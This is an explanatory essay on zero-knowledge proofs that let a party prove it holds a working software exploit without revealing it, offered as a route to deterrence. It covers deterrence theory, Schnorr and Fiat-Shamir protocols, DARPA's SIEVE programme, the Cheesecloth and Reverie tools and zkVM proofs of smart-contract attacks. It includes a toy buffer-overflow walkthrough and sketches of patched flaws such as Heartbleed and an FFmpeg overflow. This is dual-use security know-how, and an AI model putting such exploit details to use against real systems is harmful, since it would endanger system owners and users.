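# Zero-knowledge proofs of capability as a way to deter without disclosure

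## Why would a party hide a capability that could deter, and what does a zero-knowledge proof offer?

Deterrence is the use of a threat to persuade a rival not to do something. The party making the threat usually wants its rival to know what it can do. But some means of attack work only as long as the rival knows nothing about them. If a party keeps such a means secret, the rival has no reason to fear it, but revealing it lets the rival build a defence.

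Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique dating from the 1980s, let one party convince another that a statement is true while conveying nothing beyond its truth. They suggest that a state, company or AI system with a secret means of attack could prove that the means exists while keeping the method private. How far this is possible depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what deterrence requires.

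### What deterrence requires

*Grand strategy* (McCallion, 2025) distinguishes deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Under denial, a rival holds back because it expects its attack to fail. Under punishment, it thinks the attack might succeed but expects the harm from the response to outweigh the gain. A fortified border deters mainly by denial, and a nuclear missile mainly by punishment.

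Either way, the rival has to believe three things: that the other side has the means to carry out its threat, that it has the resolve to do so, and that the rival will be safe if it holds back. People tend to forget the last condition, but the economist Thomas Schelling insisted on it in *Arms and Influence*. He argued that the point of a threat is to give somebody a choice, so "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't." A rival that expects an attack whatever it does gains nothing by restraint and may even strike sooner.

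Schelling also distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence, the use of a threat to make somebody act. A compellent threat needs a deadline, but a deterrent threat is meant to stand indefinitely, so the capability behind it has to stay effective. A weapon that would work for only a week after its announcement might extort a quick concession, but it is a poor basis for lasting deterrence.

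All three conditions concern what the rival believes, and a weapon the rival has never heard of can't change those beliefs. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but it has not yet told anyone. The machine works, but it doesn't deter a rogue American general from attacking because he doesn't know it exists.

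### A flaw that the rival can patch

The Soviet leaders in the film could have announced their machine without making it less powerful, but disclosing other capabilities can weaken them. Suppose a state has found a flaw in the software that runs a rival's power grid. Sending a certain sequence of bytes to the control system gives the sender command of the circuit breakers. The state wants to use this knowledge to deter the rival from attacking the state's own grid.

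A state that has found a flaw in a rival's power grid can stay silent, but then it can use the flaw only to fight a war, not to prevent one. It can announce that it is able to switch off the grid and give no particulars. But a state with no such ability could make the same announcement just as easily, and Gartzke and Lindsay point out that this makes a vague cyber threat indistinguishable from a bluff. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, likewise expect bare assertion to meet with disbelief. If the state does give particulars, a description exact enough to convince the rival's engineers is also exact enough for them to repair the flaw. Finally, it can prove its ability by blacking out a city, but that would be carrying out the attack itself, and the engineers who investigate the blackout may well find the flaw.

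Disclosing such a secret can destroy most of its value. By Gartzke and Lindsay's account, Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of discovering it. They also note that flaws unknown to the software's maker sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars on the grey market and for almost nothing once they are public.

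A holder would not show the flaw in exchange for the rival's promise to leave it open, because the rival would gain by breaking that promise immediately. Gartzke and Lindsay find the same obstacle in older kinds of war. Japan could not use its planned attack on Pearl Harbor as a threat, because the United States could not credibly promise to ignore the warning and leave its fleet where it was.

Writers at Harvard's Belfer Center describe certain cyber weapons as "perishable", and the word fits a wider class of capabilities. A capability is perishable if a rival that learns enough about it can neutralize it, as a patch stops the attack on the grid. Nuclear missiles are the standard contrast. Soviet leaders paraded theirs through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let American satellites observe their missile and submarine bases. This made the threat more believable and left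 the missiles about as dangerous as before, because an enemy that knows a missile's range and the number of its warheads still cannot count on stopping every one, and one is enough to destroy a capital.

Many cases fall between the missile and the software flaw. Green and Long recount that in the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and its leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the boats quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets responded, and the Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published its intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. That way of listening was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces would have found it expensive to change their procedures. Drawing on such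 cases, Green and Long advise asking how replaceable a capability is and how easily the rival could counter it. *Conceal or Reveal?*, their longer study in the journal *International Security*, found that states are more likely to signal a capability when they could duplicate it and when the rival's ability to respond is in doubt.

By that standard, the flaw in the grid is a bad candidate for display, because it is easy to patch and the holder may have no other. Gartzke and Lindsay allow some exceptions even in software. An implant in hard-to-reach hardware might survive long enough after being announced to matter in a crisis, and a general reputation for skill may discourage some challengers. Neither exception helps much when a state has one good secret and needs to deter a particular rival. That state needs a way to make its claim believable without revealing the details that would let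 the rival defeat the capability.

### Convincing somebody without telling them why

Cryptographers have faced a simpler version of the same problem. Tompa, in *Zero Knowledge Interactive Proofs of Knowledge*, imagines a colleague who hands over a 500-digit number and says he knows its prime factors. He wants to be believed without revealing them.

An obvious test is to set him a task that only somebody who knows the factors could do. Taking square roots is such a task in modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by the big number. So the doubter picks a random number, squares it, and asks the colleague for a square root of the result. If he keeps succeeding, he must know the factors. But his answers soon reveal the factors to her too. When the big number is a product of two odd primes, each of these squares has four square roots, and about half the time the colleague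 will return one that lets the doubter work out the factors. For example, if the big number is 35, then 23 and 33 both have the square 4. If the doubter started from 23 and gets back 33, she adds them to make 56, and the largest number that divides both 56 and 35 is 7, a factor of 35. The test therefore convinces her but also gives away the secret, as a demonstration blackout might.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff showed in 1985 that a proof need not have this defect. The journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), replaces the written proof with an exchange of messages between a prover, who makes a claim, and a verifier, who checks it. Both may make random choices. The exact claim is called the statement, and the verifier sees all of it. The secret that makes it true, such as the factors of the big number or the bytes that open the grid, is called the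 witness.

Such a conversation has to satisfy three requirements.

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and both parties follow the rules, the verifier accepts, except perhaps with negligible probability.
- **Soundness:** a prover without a witness can convince the verifier only with negligible probability, whatever it does. The original definition concerns false statements, which have no witness at all, and it holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.
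- **Zero-knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement, even if it breaks the rules in an effort to learn more.

Soundness is useful between enemies. Goldwasser and her co-authors remark that the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know what program it is running, only to trust that its own coin tosses are random.

The zero-knowledge requirement is harder to define because the verifier does receive a record of the whole conversation. The three researchers' test was whether the verifier could have written that record alone. Suppose an efficient program, called a simulator, has no witness and never interacts with the prover, yet produces records that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. Anything the verifier could work out from a real conversation, it could also have worked out from the simulator's output, so the prover has given it no help.

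Zero knowledge requires a simulator for every strategy the verifier might follow, and Goldwasser and colleagues show why with an example. In one protocol, the verifier sends the prover a list of numbers, and the prover replies which of them are perfect squares in modular arithmetic. An honest verifier built the numbers itself and already knows the answers, but a dishonest one can include 42 and learn whether it is a square, which it may have been unable to compute.

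### One round of Schnorr's protocol

The protocol in *Efficient Identification and Signatures for Smart Cards* (Schnorr, 1990) uses only modular arithmetic and is short enough to work through by hand. With 23 as the modulus, the successive powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. The cycle has eleven numbers, so 2 has order 11, and only an exponent's remainder after division by 11 matters.

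The prover has a secret number x = 7 and has published y = 13, which is 2 to the power 7 modulo 23. The prover claims to know the exponent that produces 13. With a modulus this small, anyone can find the exponent by listing the powers of 2. When the modulus is a well-chosen prime hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a practical way to find it on an ordinary computer. Finding the exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the protocol's security depends on that problem being hard.

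1. The prover picks a random number r = 5 and sends t = 2⁵, which is 9 modulo 23.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge c between 0 and 10, say 3, and sends it.
3. The prover computes s = r + c·x = 5 + 3·7 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11, and sends 4.
4. The verifier checks that 2ˢ equals t·yᶜ. On the left, 2⁴ = 16. On the right, 13³ is 12 modulo 23, and 9·12 = 108, which is 16 as well. The verifier accepts.

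The check always succeeds for an honest prover, because 2 to the power r + cx is 2ʳ multiplied by the c-th power of 2ˣ. This property is called completeness. The value t acts as a commitment, which is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it and that its maker can open later by revealing the secret. Sending 9 ties the prover to r = 5 before it has seen the challenge, and with a large modulus the verifier cannot work back from t to r. In this protocol the prover never opens the commitment. It sends s instead, in which r masks x. Another common way to commit is to publish a hash of the secret combined with a long random number. A hash is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The proof has to show that the committed secret is valid, because a commitment alone does not.

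The verifier has reason to believe that the prover knows x because a prover able to answer two different challenges for the same t could calculate x from the answers. For example, after sending t = 9, the prover would answer c = 3 with 4, and c = 5 with 5 + 35 = 40, which is 7 modulo 11. The challenges differ by 2 and the answers by 3. Since r is the same in both answers, 2·x must equal 3 modulo 11. The only x that fits is 7, because 14 is 3 more than 11. For the same reason, the prover must never use the same r twice, or the verifier can calculate x.

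This makes the protocol a proof of knowledge, which shows that the prover holds a witness and not merely that one exists. Proving existence alone would be useless in Schnorr's case, because 13 is on the list of powers of 2 and everybody already knows that some exponent exists. The power grid is similar. Any large program probably has some flaw, and the rival has no reason to fear the state across the border until that state has found one. Cryptographers define what it means for a machine to know something by using an extractor, a procedure that runs the prover, rewinds it to an earlier moment and runs it again with a different challenge. *On Σ-protocols* (Damgård, 2010) explains informally that if one can pull the information out of the prover, it must have been in there. A real verifier cannot rewind the prover, as lecture notes from UT Austin explain, which is how the same protocol can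 prove knowledge without revealing any of it.

A prover without x can still pass if it guesses the challenge correctly. Suppose it guesses 3. It picks an answer, say 6, and works backwards to the t that satisfies the check, which is 13. If the verifier does choose 3, the prover passes, because 2⁶ = 64 and 13·12 = 156 are both 18 modulo 23. It has no answer to any other challenge. With eleven possible challenges, its probability of passing is 1/11 for one round and about one in 26 billion for ten rounds in a row. Schnorr's own design had 2⁷² possible challenges, so one round was enough.

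The cheat's trick also serves as the simulator. Someone who does not know x can choose c and s at random, calculate the matching t, and produce a record that passes the check. In the toy example there are 121 valid records, one for each pair of c and s, and an honest conversation and the simulator both produce each of them with the same probability. A verifier that follows the protocol therefore gets nothing from the conversation that it could not have produced by itself.

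A dishonest verifier might choose its challenge based on t. With eleven possible challenges, the simulator can guess the challenge and start again whenever the guess is wrong, but with 2⁷² this would take far too long. Schnorr therefore conceded that the scheme is not zero-knowledge. Damgård calls it "honest verifier zero-knowledge", a weaker property that is still useful as a building block. Block (2026), in *CS 594*, a course on advanced cryptography, counts roughly 24 notions of zero-knowledge and observes that people who use the term usually guarantee only the honest-verifier kind.

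### A proof that anyone can check

So far the verifier has to take part. *How To Prove Yourself* (Fiat and Shamir, 1987) introduced a way to avoid this. The prover chooses t as before, but then computes the challenge c itself, as a hash of t and the statement. The prover can't steer c, because the output of a good hash function is like a random draw. It has to settle on t before it can find out c, just as it did with a live verifier. The prover then calculates s and publishes everything, so anyone can recompute the hash and do the check.

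This would be worthless with the toy numbers, because a cheat could privately try one t after another and would need about eleven attempts to hit a challenge it had guessed. The set of challenges must be large enough to make this search infeasible. Schnorr used the same method to turn his protocol into a digital signature, hashing the message along with t, and estimated that forging a signature would take about 2⁷² steps.

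The method is still in everyday use, and *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft specification for the Internet Research Task Force, sets out how software should apply it. The hash also prevents a dishonest verifier from choosing the challenge. According to the draft, the method turns an interactive proof that is zero-knowledge for honest verifiers into a non-interactive proof that is zero-knowledge for any verifier.

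A record of a live conversation convinces only the verifier who took part in it, because an outsider cannot tell whether that verifier faked the record with a simulator. A hashed proof is transferable, so it convinces anyone who sees it. The prover can publish it to the whole world at once, but cannot later deny making the claim.

### From exponents to almost anything

Moving from proofs about exponents to proofs about power grids requires a more general result. In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, from the mid-1980s, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof, assuming secure encryption exists. A statement is in NP if it has a reasonably short witness that a computer can check quickly, however long the witness might take to find. "This 500-digit number has a factor below this limit" is in NP. So is "this program, given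 some input of at most a thousand bytes, will hand over control within a million steps", since anyone who has the input can run the program and check.

Their construction uses commitments and deals with a single puzzle, which is to colour each point in a network of points and lines with one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A prover who has a solution shuffles the three colours at random, commits to the colour of every point, and lets the verifier choose one line. The prover then opens the commitments for the two points on that line, and the verifier checks that the colours differ. Because of the shuffle, the verifier sees only two different colours picked at random, which it could have generated itself. If the prover has no solution, at least one line will fail this check, and the verifier will almost certainly choose such a line over many rounds, each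 with a fresh shuffle. For a network with 1,000 lines, a prover with no solution would pass 10,000 rounds with a probability of at most about 1 in 22,000, and more rounds can make that probability as small as required.

One colouring puzzle is enough because it is NP-complete, so a mechanical procedure can translate any NP statement into a network and its witness into a colouring. The translation can be enormous, and the theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, not that it is practical. Still, it shows that zero-knowledge proofs apply beyond number theory. If someone can define precisely what makes a secret work, and a computer could check the secret quickly, then the holder can prove that it has one without revealing it.

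Decades after the theorem, Ami Rojkes Dombe proposed using such proofs for deterrence in an article for the website Security Affairs. Dombe imagines an attacker who could destroy an opponent's electric grid and wants to protect its own. Deterrence fails if the attacker uses the weapon, but it also fails if the attacker doesn't, because the opponent remains unsure that the weapon exists. Dombe suggests that a zero-knowledge proof could convince the opponent while keeping the weapon secret, but presents this as an initial idea that needs further research. The American military was interested in something similar by July 2019, when Space Daily's *Generating Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Defense Capabilities* (2019) described verifying a relevant capability while hiding its sensitive details as a possible use for the Department of Defense. Less than two years later, according to DARPA's *Researchers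 Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021), two research teams had proved that they could exploit vulnerable software without revealing how.

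## How can one prove a working exploit without showing it?

The theorem of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson covers software exploits. But a proof system works on equations, so the prover and verifier first have to write equations that describe how the program runs on the malicious input and what is wrong with that run.

### From a malicious input to a set of equations

*Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs*, a blog post from the security company Trail of Bits, describes the usual method. The two parties agree on the exact bytes of the program, the initial contents of memory, and the number of execution steps. They also define an outcome the program should never produce, in terms a computer can test, such as "the processor reaches the instruction that opens the lock" rather than "the attacker takes over". All of this is public and belongs to the statement. The witness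 is the input together with the execution trace, a record of the processor's state at every step.

A toy electronic lock, for example, stores the entered code in memory cells 10 to 13. Cell 14 holds the number of the instruction the program should go to after reading the code. The program sets it to 50, where the checking routine begins. The forbidden outcome is reaching instruction 90, which opens the lock. No input should lead there, because the owner has deleted the correct code.

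The programmer forgot to limit the length of the code. An attacker sends five numbers: 7, 7, 7, 7 and 90. The first four fill the cells meant for the code, and the fifth replaces the 50 in cell 14. The program then reads the 90 in cell 14 and opens the lock. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. The attacker wants to prove that the lock can be opened while keeping the five numbers and the role of cell 14 secret.

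The left column below lists the memory operations in time order, and the right column lists them sorted by cell. Each step stands for several instructions on a real processor.

| In order of time | Sorted by cell |
|---|---|
| Step 1: write 50 to cell 14 | Cell 10: step 2 writes 7 |
| Step 2: write 7 to cell 10 | Cell 11: step 3 writes 7 |
| Step 3: write 7 to cell 11 | Cell 12: step 4 writes 7 |
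| Step 4: write 7 to cell 12 | Cell 13: step 5 writes 7 |
| Step 5: write 7 to cell 13 | Cell 14: step 1 writes 50 |
| Step 6: write 90 to cell 14 | Cell 14: step 6 writes 90 |
| Step 7: read 90 from cell 14 and jump there | Cell 14: step 7 reads 90 |

The equations form a circuit, a fixed network of simple operations with no loops. It contains one copy of the processor for every step, and each copy checks that one state can follow from the state before it. For the position in the program, the equation is

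p′ = j·v + (1 − j)·(p + 1)

where p is the number of the current instruction, p′ is the number of the next one, v is the value just read from memory, and j is 1 if the current instruction is a jump and 0 if it is not. At step 7, j = 1 and v = 90, so p′ has to be 90. When j = 0, the program simply moves on by one. Other equations force j to match the instruction that the program really has at position p. Every copy needs the equations for every instruction the processor knows, because a copy built only for the instruction that ran would show the verifier which one it was.

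These equations do not check that v is correct, so a prover with no exploit could send the harmless code 7, 7, 7, 7 and claim that cell 14 contained 90. The circuit could prevent this by carrying all of memory from each step to the next, but Trail of Bits calculates that such a circuit would take up at least 5 gigabytes for a run of only 100 instructions with 50 megabytes of memory.

Using a sorted list requires much less computation. The list groups operations by cell and puts each group in time order, so the circuit only has to compare neighbouring lines to check that each read returns the value in the line above it. The false claim fails because the list would show 50 going into cell 14 and 90 coming out. The prover could hide this by adding a fake write of 90, but then the two lists would no longer contain the same operations.

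The circuit therefore also has to check that one list is a rearrangement of the other, without revealing either. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, do this with a single random number. They turn each line into a number, subtract a random x from every number, and multiply the results within each list. Suppose the lists are 3, 5, 8 and 8, 3, 5, and x is 2. Both products are 18. If the prover had changed the 5 in one list to a 6, that list's product would be 24. Lists with different contents can still give the same product for some values of x, but for lists of n numbers there are fewer than n such values. With a million lines and x drawn from the numbers below a prime near 2⁶⁴, the probability of picking one of them is less than one in ten trillion. The prover has to commit to both lists before it learns x, because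 otherwise it could choose lists with different contents whose products match.

The last equation requires the position after step 7 to be 90. If all the equations hold, the prover knows an input that opens the lock. The verifier has seen the program, the forbidden instruction and the number of steps, but not the five numbers or either list. The details the verifier has seen may still hint at the flaw.

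### The SIEVE programme

Real programs run for thousands or millions of steps, and in 2019 proof systems could not handle circuits of that size. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to change this with *Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation (SIEVE)* (2019), a call for proposals dated 12 July. The agency particularly wanted proofs about cyber capabilities, because the American government had long found these hard to discuss verifiably without giving away sensitive information, a problem very close to that of deterrence.

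The call planned four years of work in phases of 18, 18 and 12 months. Some teams would express useful statements as circuits, others would build software to prove them efficiently, and others would work on proofs that could withstand quantum computers. A statement might be that a program has an exploitable flaw, that a machine-learning system was trained only on permitted data, or that a particular actor carried out a cyberattack.

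SIEVE's priorities also differed from those of cryptocurrency developers, who had funded much of the recent progress. A payment system needs small proofs that thousands of computers can check quickly, and the prover can do a lot of work for each one because the statements are simple. Proving an exploit may require a circuit with billions of gates, or elementary operations, so the prover's work matters most. DARPA was willing to consider proofs that took a day on powerful computers with a fast connection. It wanted the time per gate on a modern desktop to be under 10 microseconds in the first phase and under 0.1 microseconds in the last.

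The software company Galois won a $12.6 million contract on 17 April 2020, and Stealth Software Technologies received $8.5 million for the first phase later that month, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks Stealth Software to help advance trusted computing and cryptography* (2020). Trail of Bits partnered with Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University. In April 2021, DARPA announced demonstrations by Galois and Trail of Bits. Galois took about eight minutes to prove a flaw in GRIT, a program that converts images for the Game Boy Advance. Trail of Bits proved that it could open a smart lock. Josh Baron, who ran SIEVE, told DARPA's news service that the researchers had locked the device and thrown away the key before they broke in.

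### Exploits for a real processor

The lock came from Microcorruption, a public set of hacking exercises. Each gives the player the compiled program of a lock that uses the MSP430, a small processor common in embedded devices, and the player has to find an input that opens it. The exercises suit a proof because every solution produces the same forbidden outcome, a call to the system's unlock function.

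Green and colleagues worked from the compiled program and did not need its source code, the human-readable text that a compiler turns into the program. This matters for deterrence because a state that attacks a rival's equipment will often have only the compiled version. Working from the compiled program also makes the result more meaningful. Green and colleagues distinguish a vulnerability, a weakness that might be useful, from an exploit, an input that makes real use of it. Automated testing finds many bugs that never become exploits because the compiler or the processor's defences prevent it. They argue that proving an exploit requires modelling the processor on which it will run.

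The MSP430 has only 27 instructions, but a single one can add the contents of two memory cells and store the sum, which takes two reads and a write. Fetching the instruction can take three more reads. The circuit therefore checks six memory operations per step. Each step takes 10,691 AND gates in total, about a third of them for memory bookkeeping.

To turn this circuit into a proof, the team used a technique called MPC-in-the-head. MPC stands for multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute something from secret data that none of them can see. Each party holds one share of every secret. For example, a secret bit with the value 1 might be split into the three shares 0, 1 and 0. The shares add up to 1, but any two of them look random.

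In MPC-in-the-head, the prover simulates a multiparty computation on its own computer. It splits the witness into shares among the simulated parties, runs them as they evaluate the circuit, and commits to a record of everything each party received and sent. The verifier then picks one party at random, and the prover opens the records of all the others. The verifier checks that these parties followed the rules and that their messages agree. It learns nothing about the witness, because without the missing share the opened ones are random numbers.

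A prover without a witness has to falsify at least one party's record, and it avoids detection only if the verifier leaves that record closed. With 64 parties, the chance of this is one in 64. The chance of avoiding detection in all of 22 separate runs is below one in 2¹²⁸. The version that Green and colleagues used also relies on random numbers that the prover prepares in advance. The verifier tests these by opening some of the preparations completely.

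A hash can determine which records to open, as in the method of Fiat and Shamir, so the finished proof is a file that anyone can check. Green and colleagues wanted this because someone who holds a valuable exploit may be unwilling to let strangers connect to the computer where it is stored, and a file can be copied from a machine that has no network connection.

The drawback is that file's large size. Green and colleagues compared Reverie, their proof software, with others on a standard task, 511 rounds of a hash function. Reverie took 8 seconds and produced a proof of 114 megabytes. The older library libsnark took about 23 minutes, including preparation, but its proof was far smaller than a kilobyte. The comparison favors Reverie, which had 32 processor cores while the others used one, but the difference in speed is large enough to explain why they chose it.

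The following results cover five of the exercises.

| Exercise | What the exploit does | Processor cycles | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Uses a password left in the program | 2,392 | 22 s | 7 s | 295 MB |
| Hanoi | Overflows a buffer | 6,199 | 25 s | 18 s | 322 MB |
| Johannesburg | Overflows a buffer despite a guard value | 6,311 | 26 s | 19 s | 332 MB |
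| Novosibirsk | Abuses a text-formatting function | 19,833 | 89 s | 63 s | 1.1 GB |
| Vladivostok | Defeats randomized memory addresses | 50,823 | 454 s | 152 s | 6 GB |

Progress was quick. *Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* (Perez, 2021) had reported about six minutes for a trace of 12,000 instructions, although on a computer with 8 cores instead of 32.

Many systems place a program at a random address each time it starts, so an attacker doesn't know where to aim. The MSP430 system in the Vladivostok result has only 16 random bits for this, or 65,536 possibilities. A prover working alone could try them until one suits its exploit, then publish a valid proof for that case. The proof would show only that the exploit works for at least one random value. Green and colleagues offer an interactive alternative in which the prover commits to its input before the verifier supplies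 the random value. Success then means that the exploit works reasonably often. A rival assessing the threat would want the interactive version, but would have to take part in it.

Processors with more instructions are harder to model. Trail of Bits planned to move on to x86, the family used in most desktop computers, which has some 3,000 instructions. It estimated that a full model might need around 100,000 gates per step, and that the proof of a 10,000-instruction exploit would then take up 48 gigabytes. It proposed modeling only the instructions that a given program contains, typically a few hundred.

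### Flaws in larger programs

Galois started from source code, so it could choose a processor that suited the proof. Its tool, Cheesecloth (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023), takes programs in C, C++ or Rust. Existing compilers translate these into LLVM, a common intermediate language, and Cheesecloth translates the LLVM into instructions for MicroRAM, an imaginary processor designed to need few gates. The prover and the verifier run the same translation on the same program, so they get the same circuit.

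The forbidden outcome can be a whole class of error, such as any use of memory that the program has not reserved or has already released. Tracking every address would take a lot of computation, but the prover knows in advance where the error will occur, so it commits to that address without revealing it, and the circuit tracks only that one. The prover may also choose where in memory the program's data will sit. The circuit checks that no two blocks of data overlap, so that the prover cannot use this choice to create an error.

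Cheesecloth saves work in three main ways.

- **Public preparation:** everything the program does before it touches secret input, such as reading its settings, can happen outside the proof. For OpenSSL, the encryption library used in the hardest test, this reduced the run from 25 million steps to 1.3 million.
- **Ready-made segments:** the circuit contains small, specialized pieces for particular stretches of code. A hidden routing network connects them, so the verifier cannot tell which pieces the run used or in what order. This made the GRIT circuit 41% smaller, but the OpenSSL circuit only 6% smaller.
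- **Shared memory slots:** most instructions do not touch memory, so two neighbouring steps can share the equipment for one memory operation. This saved another 2% to 3%.

FFmpeg, a video tool built into many browsers and media players, was the middle-sized test. Older versions calculated the end of a memory block from the height in an image file. The team made a GIF with a misleading height that caused FFmpeg to write outside the block, then proved that they had such a file.

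OpenSSL was harder because its flaw, Heartbleed, leaks information without breaking any rule about a single state of the processor. One computer can send another a short message and ask for it back to confirm that the connection is alive. The request states the message's length, and the faulty version of OpenSSL did not check it against the actual message. If the sender claimed a greater length, the server also returned whatever lay next in its memory, which could include other people's passwords.

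By the usual definition, a program leaks a secret if changing only the secret changes what an outsider sees. Comparing the two cases takes two runs of the program, so the obvious proof would need a circuit twice as large. Cheesecloth, by Cuéllar and colleagues, instead labels each piece of data with its owner. Security tools often do this, but they tend to label anything computed from a secret, even if the result would have been the same whatever the secret was. Such false alarms are acceptable in a warning but not in a proof. Cheesecloth keeps a definite label only when the program copies data unchanged and, if the origin is unclear, marks it as unknown. It therefore misses some leaks but doesn't report false ones.

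In the test, one user logged in with a password, and a second connection then sent the malicious request. The circuit showed that data labeled as the first user's had left through the second user's connection. Labels made the circuit 30.6% smaller than the two-run version. The statement did not mention the message-return feature.

Galois kept improving its software until its part in SIEVE ended in 2024. The times in the last two columns below come from Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs*, and the other figures from the 2023 paper.

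| Program | Steps | Gates | Time and data exchanged, 2023 paper | Galois's first time | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 5,000 | 324 million | 2 min 42 s, 416 MB | 17 min (October 2020) | 1 min 33 s |
| FFmpeg | 79,000 | 8.4 billion | 1 h 10 min, 10 GB | 1 h 47 min (April 2021) | 10 min 29 s |
| OpenSSL | 1.3 million | 160 billion | 23 h 41 min, 203 GB | 2 days 23 h (April 2022) | 7 h 45 min |

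The 2023 paper's table of results gives the OpenSSL figures used here, but its text gives about 37 hours and 460 gigabytes. At the lower of the two times, the proof took about half a microsecond per gate on a machine with 128 cores. Galois's own times fell by a factor of 9 to 11, although it describes the improvements as orders of magnitude.

Even so, a day's computing is trivial next to the years a state might spend on a cyber weapon. The proofs were also interactive, which is a greater problem for deterrence because the rival would have to stay connected to its enemy for hours and exchange hundreds of gigabytes to learn something it might prefer not to know. Every flaw used in these tests was already public and had been repaired, so nobody had yet relied on the method to protect a real secret.

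### Letting an ordinary program do the checking

Both teams had to build a specialized compiler and a circuit for a particular kind of processor. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) makes most of that work unnecessary. It is software that proves an ordinary program ran correctly on secret input. Its developers build the circuit for one general-purpose processor, and anyone can then prove statements by writing a program for that processor.

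To use a zkVM for the toy lock, the prover would write a short checking program, perhaps in Rust. The checker takes the five numbers as secret input, simulates the lock, and outputs "yes" only if the lock reaches instruction 90. A standard compiler translates the checker for the zkVM's processor. The zkVM then runs it, records the trace and produces the proof. The verifier receives the output, the proof and a fingerprint of the checker. It still has to read the checker's source code, because the proof shows only that the checker output "yes", and a faulty checker could do that even if the five numbers don't work.

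Simulating one processor on another adds many steps, but the prover no longer has to design any circuits. Most of the zkVMs examined in *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh, 2026) use RISC-V, a standard set of processor instructions, because good compilers for it already exist. The circuit still checks that each state follows from the previous one and that each memory read returns the value last written there. Two of these zkVMs, RISC Zero and ZisK, sort the memory operations as in the toy example, while SP1 and several others do an equivalent check without sorting.

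The proofs can also be small enough to fit in a newspaper advertisement, whereas the Vladivostok proof would fill a DVD. In the Ethereum systems that the survey covers, the prover divides a long series of transactions into batches and proves them in parallel. It then makes a new proof that two of the earlier proofs are valid and that the first batch ends where the second begins. It repeats this until a single proof covers all the batches, and it can then convert that proof into a form of less than 200 bytes.

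Despite the name, a zkVM does not always hide its input. OtterSec (2026), a security firm that looked for flaws in several zkVMs, notes that some only verify computations and are not fully zero-knowledge. That is harmless for a payment network that publishes its transactions anyway, but someone who used such a zkVM to prove that an exploit works might reveal the exploit. Google relied on the input staying hidden when it used a zkVM in 2026 to prove an attack that it withheld.

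### Attacks on smart contracts

Developers soon applied zkVMs to smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that often control large sums of money. Smart contracts are unusually well suited to such proofs. Their code and data are public, and thousands of computers must get identical results from each transaction, so the results can't depend on timing or on the quirks of one machine. The forbidden outcome, money leaving an account that the attacker does not own, is also usually easy to define.

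RISC Zero's *Revolutionizing DeFi Security* presents an early example called zkPoEX, which proved a simple reentrancy attack. In such an attack, a contract pays out money before it updates its records, and the recipient requests the same money again before the update.

*zkPoEX*, zkoranges's documentation for the tool, explains what a proof now covers. The prover picks a real Ethereum block, which fixes the balances and the code of every contract. The proof establishes that a transaction starting from that point would have succeeded and had certain public effects, such as reducing a given account from one balance to another. The prover never sends the transaction. The prover can also change some balances at the start, so a careful verifier will insist on a condition that rules this out.

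The documentation lists several limits on what the tool can prove. The tool handles a single transaction, so it cannot show an attack that unfolds over several blocks. It does not prove that the chosen block belongs to the real chain, so the verifier has to look that up. It also cannot prove that the transfer was illegitimate. A proof that an account went from 100 coins to zero is alarming only if the owner did not authorize the payment, so the conditions being proved have to be strict enough to rule out an authorized payment.

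By 2026 some developers were adding disclosure mechanisms. *Orchid Mantis* (unprovable, 2026), a project posted under that pseudonym on 31 May, combines SP1 proofs with a time lock. The prover encrypts the details so that they become readable on a set date, when drand, a public network that issues random values on a schedule, releases the value needed to decrypt them. An entry in Rekor, a public log, records the proof. The time lock suits a researcher who wants to give a software company a deadline for a repair. In Schelling's terms, it fits compellence better than deterrence, because the capability would expire on the chosen date.

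None of these tools was a finished product. Orchid Mantis was released as experimental software, at version 0.1, and zkPoEX as a research prototype. Cheesecloth and Reverie were publicly available, but they also came out of research projects.

### Exploits that are hard to state

All these methods assume that someone can write down how the target behaves, and this assumption fails for attacks on hardware. Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws made public in 2018, let an attacker infer secrets from how long a processor takes to perform operations, but a processor's instruction set does not specify those times. Row Hammer attacks access some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their values. An accurate trace of such an attack would contain a read that does not match the latest write, so the memory check would reject it.

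Green and colleagues leave these attacks out. They consider the loss small because they knew of no documented case and only the most sophisticated attackers could carry out such an attack. That is reasonable for a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, but it is less reassuring for deterrence between states, because the parties are likely to be that sophisticated.

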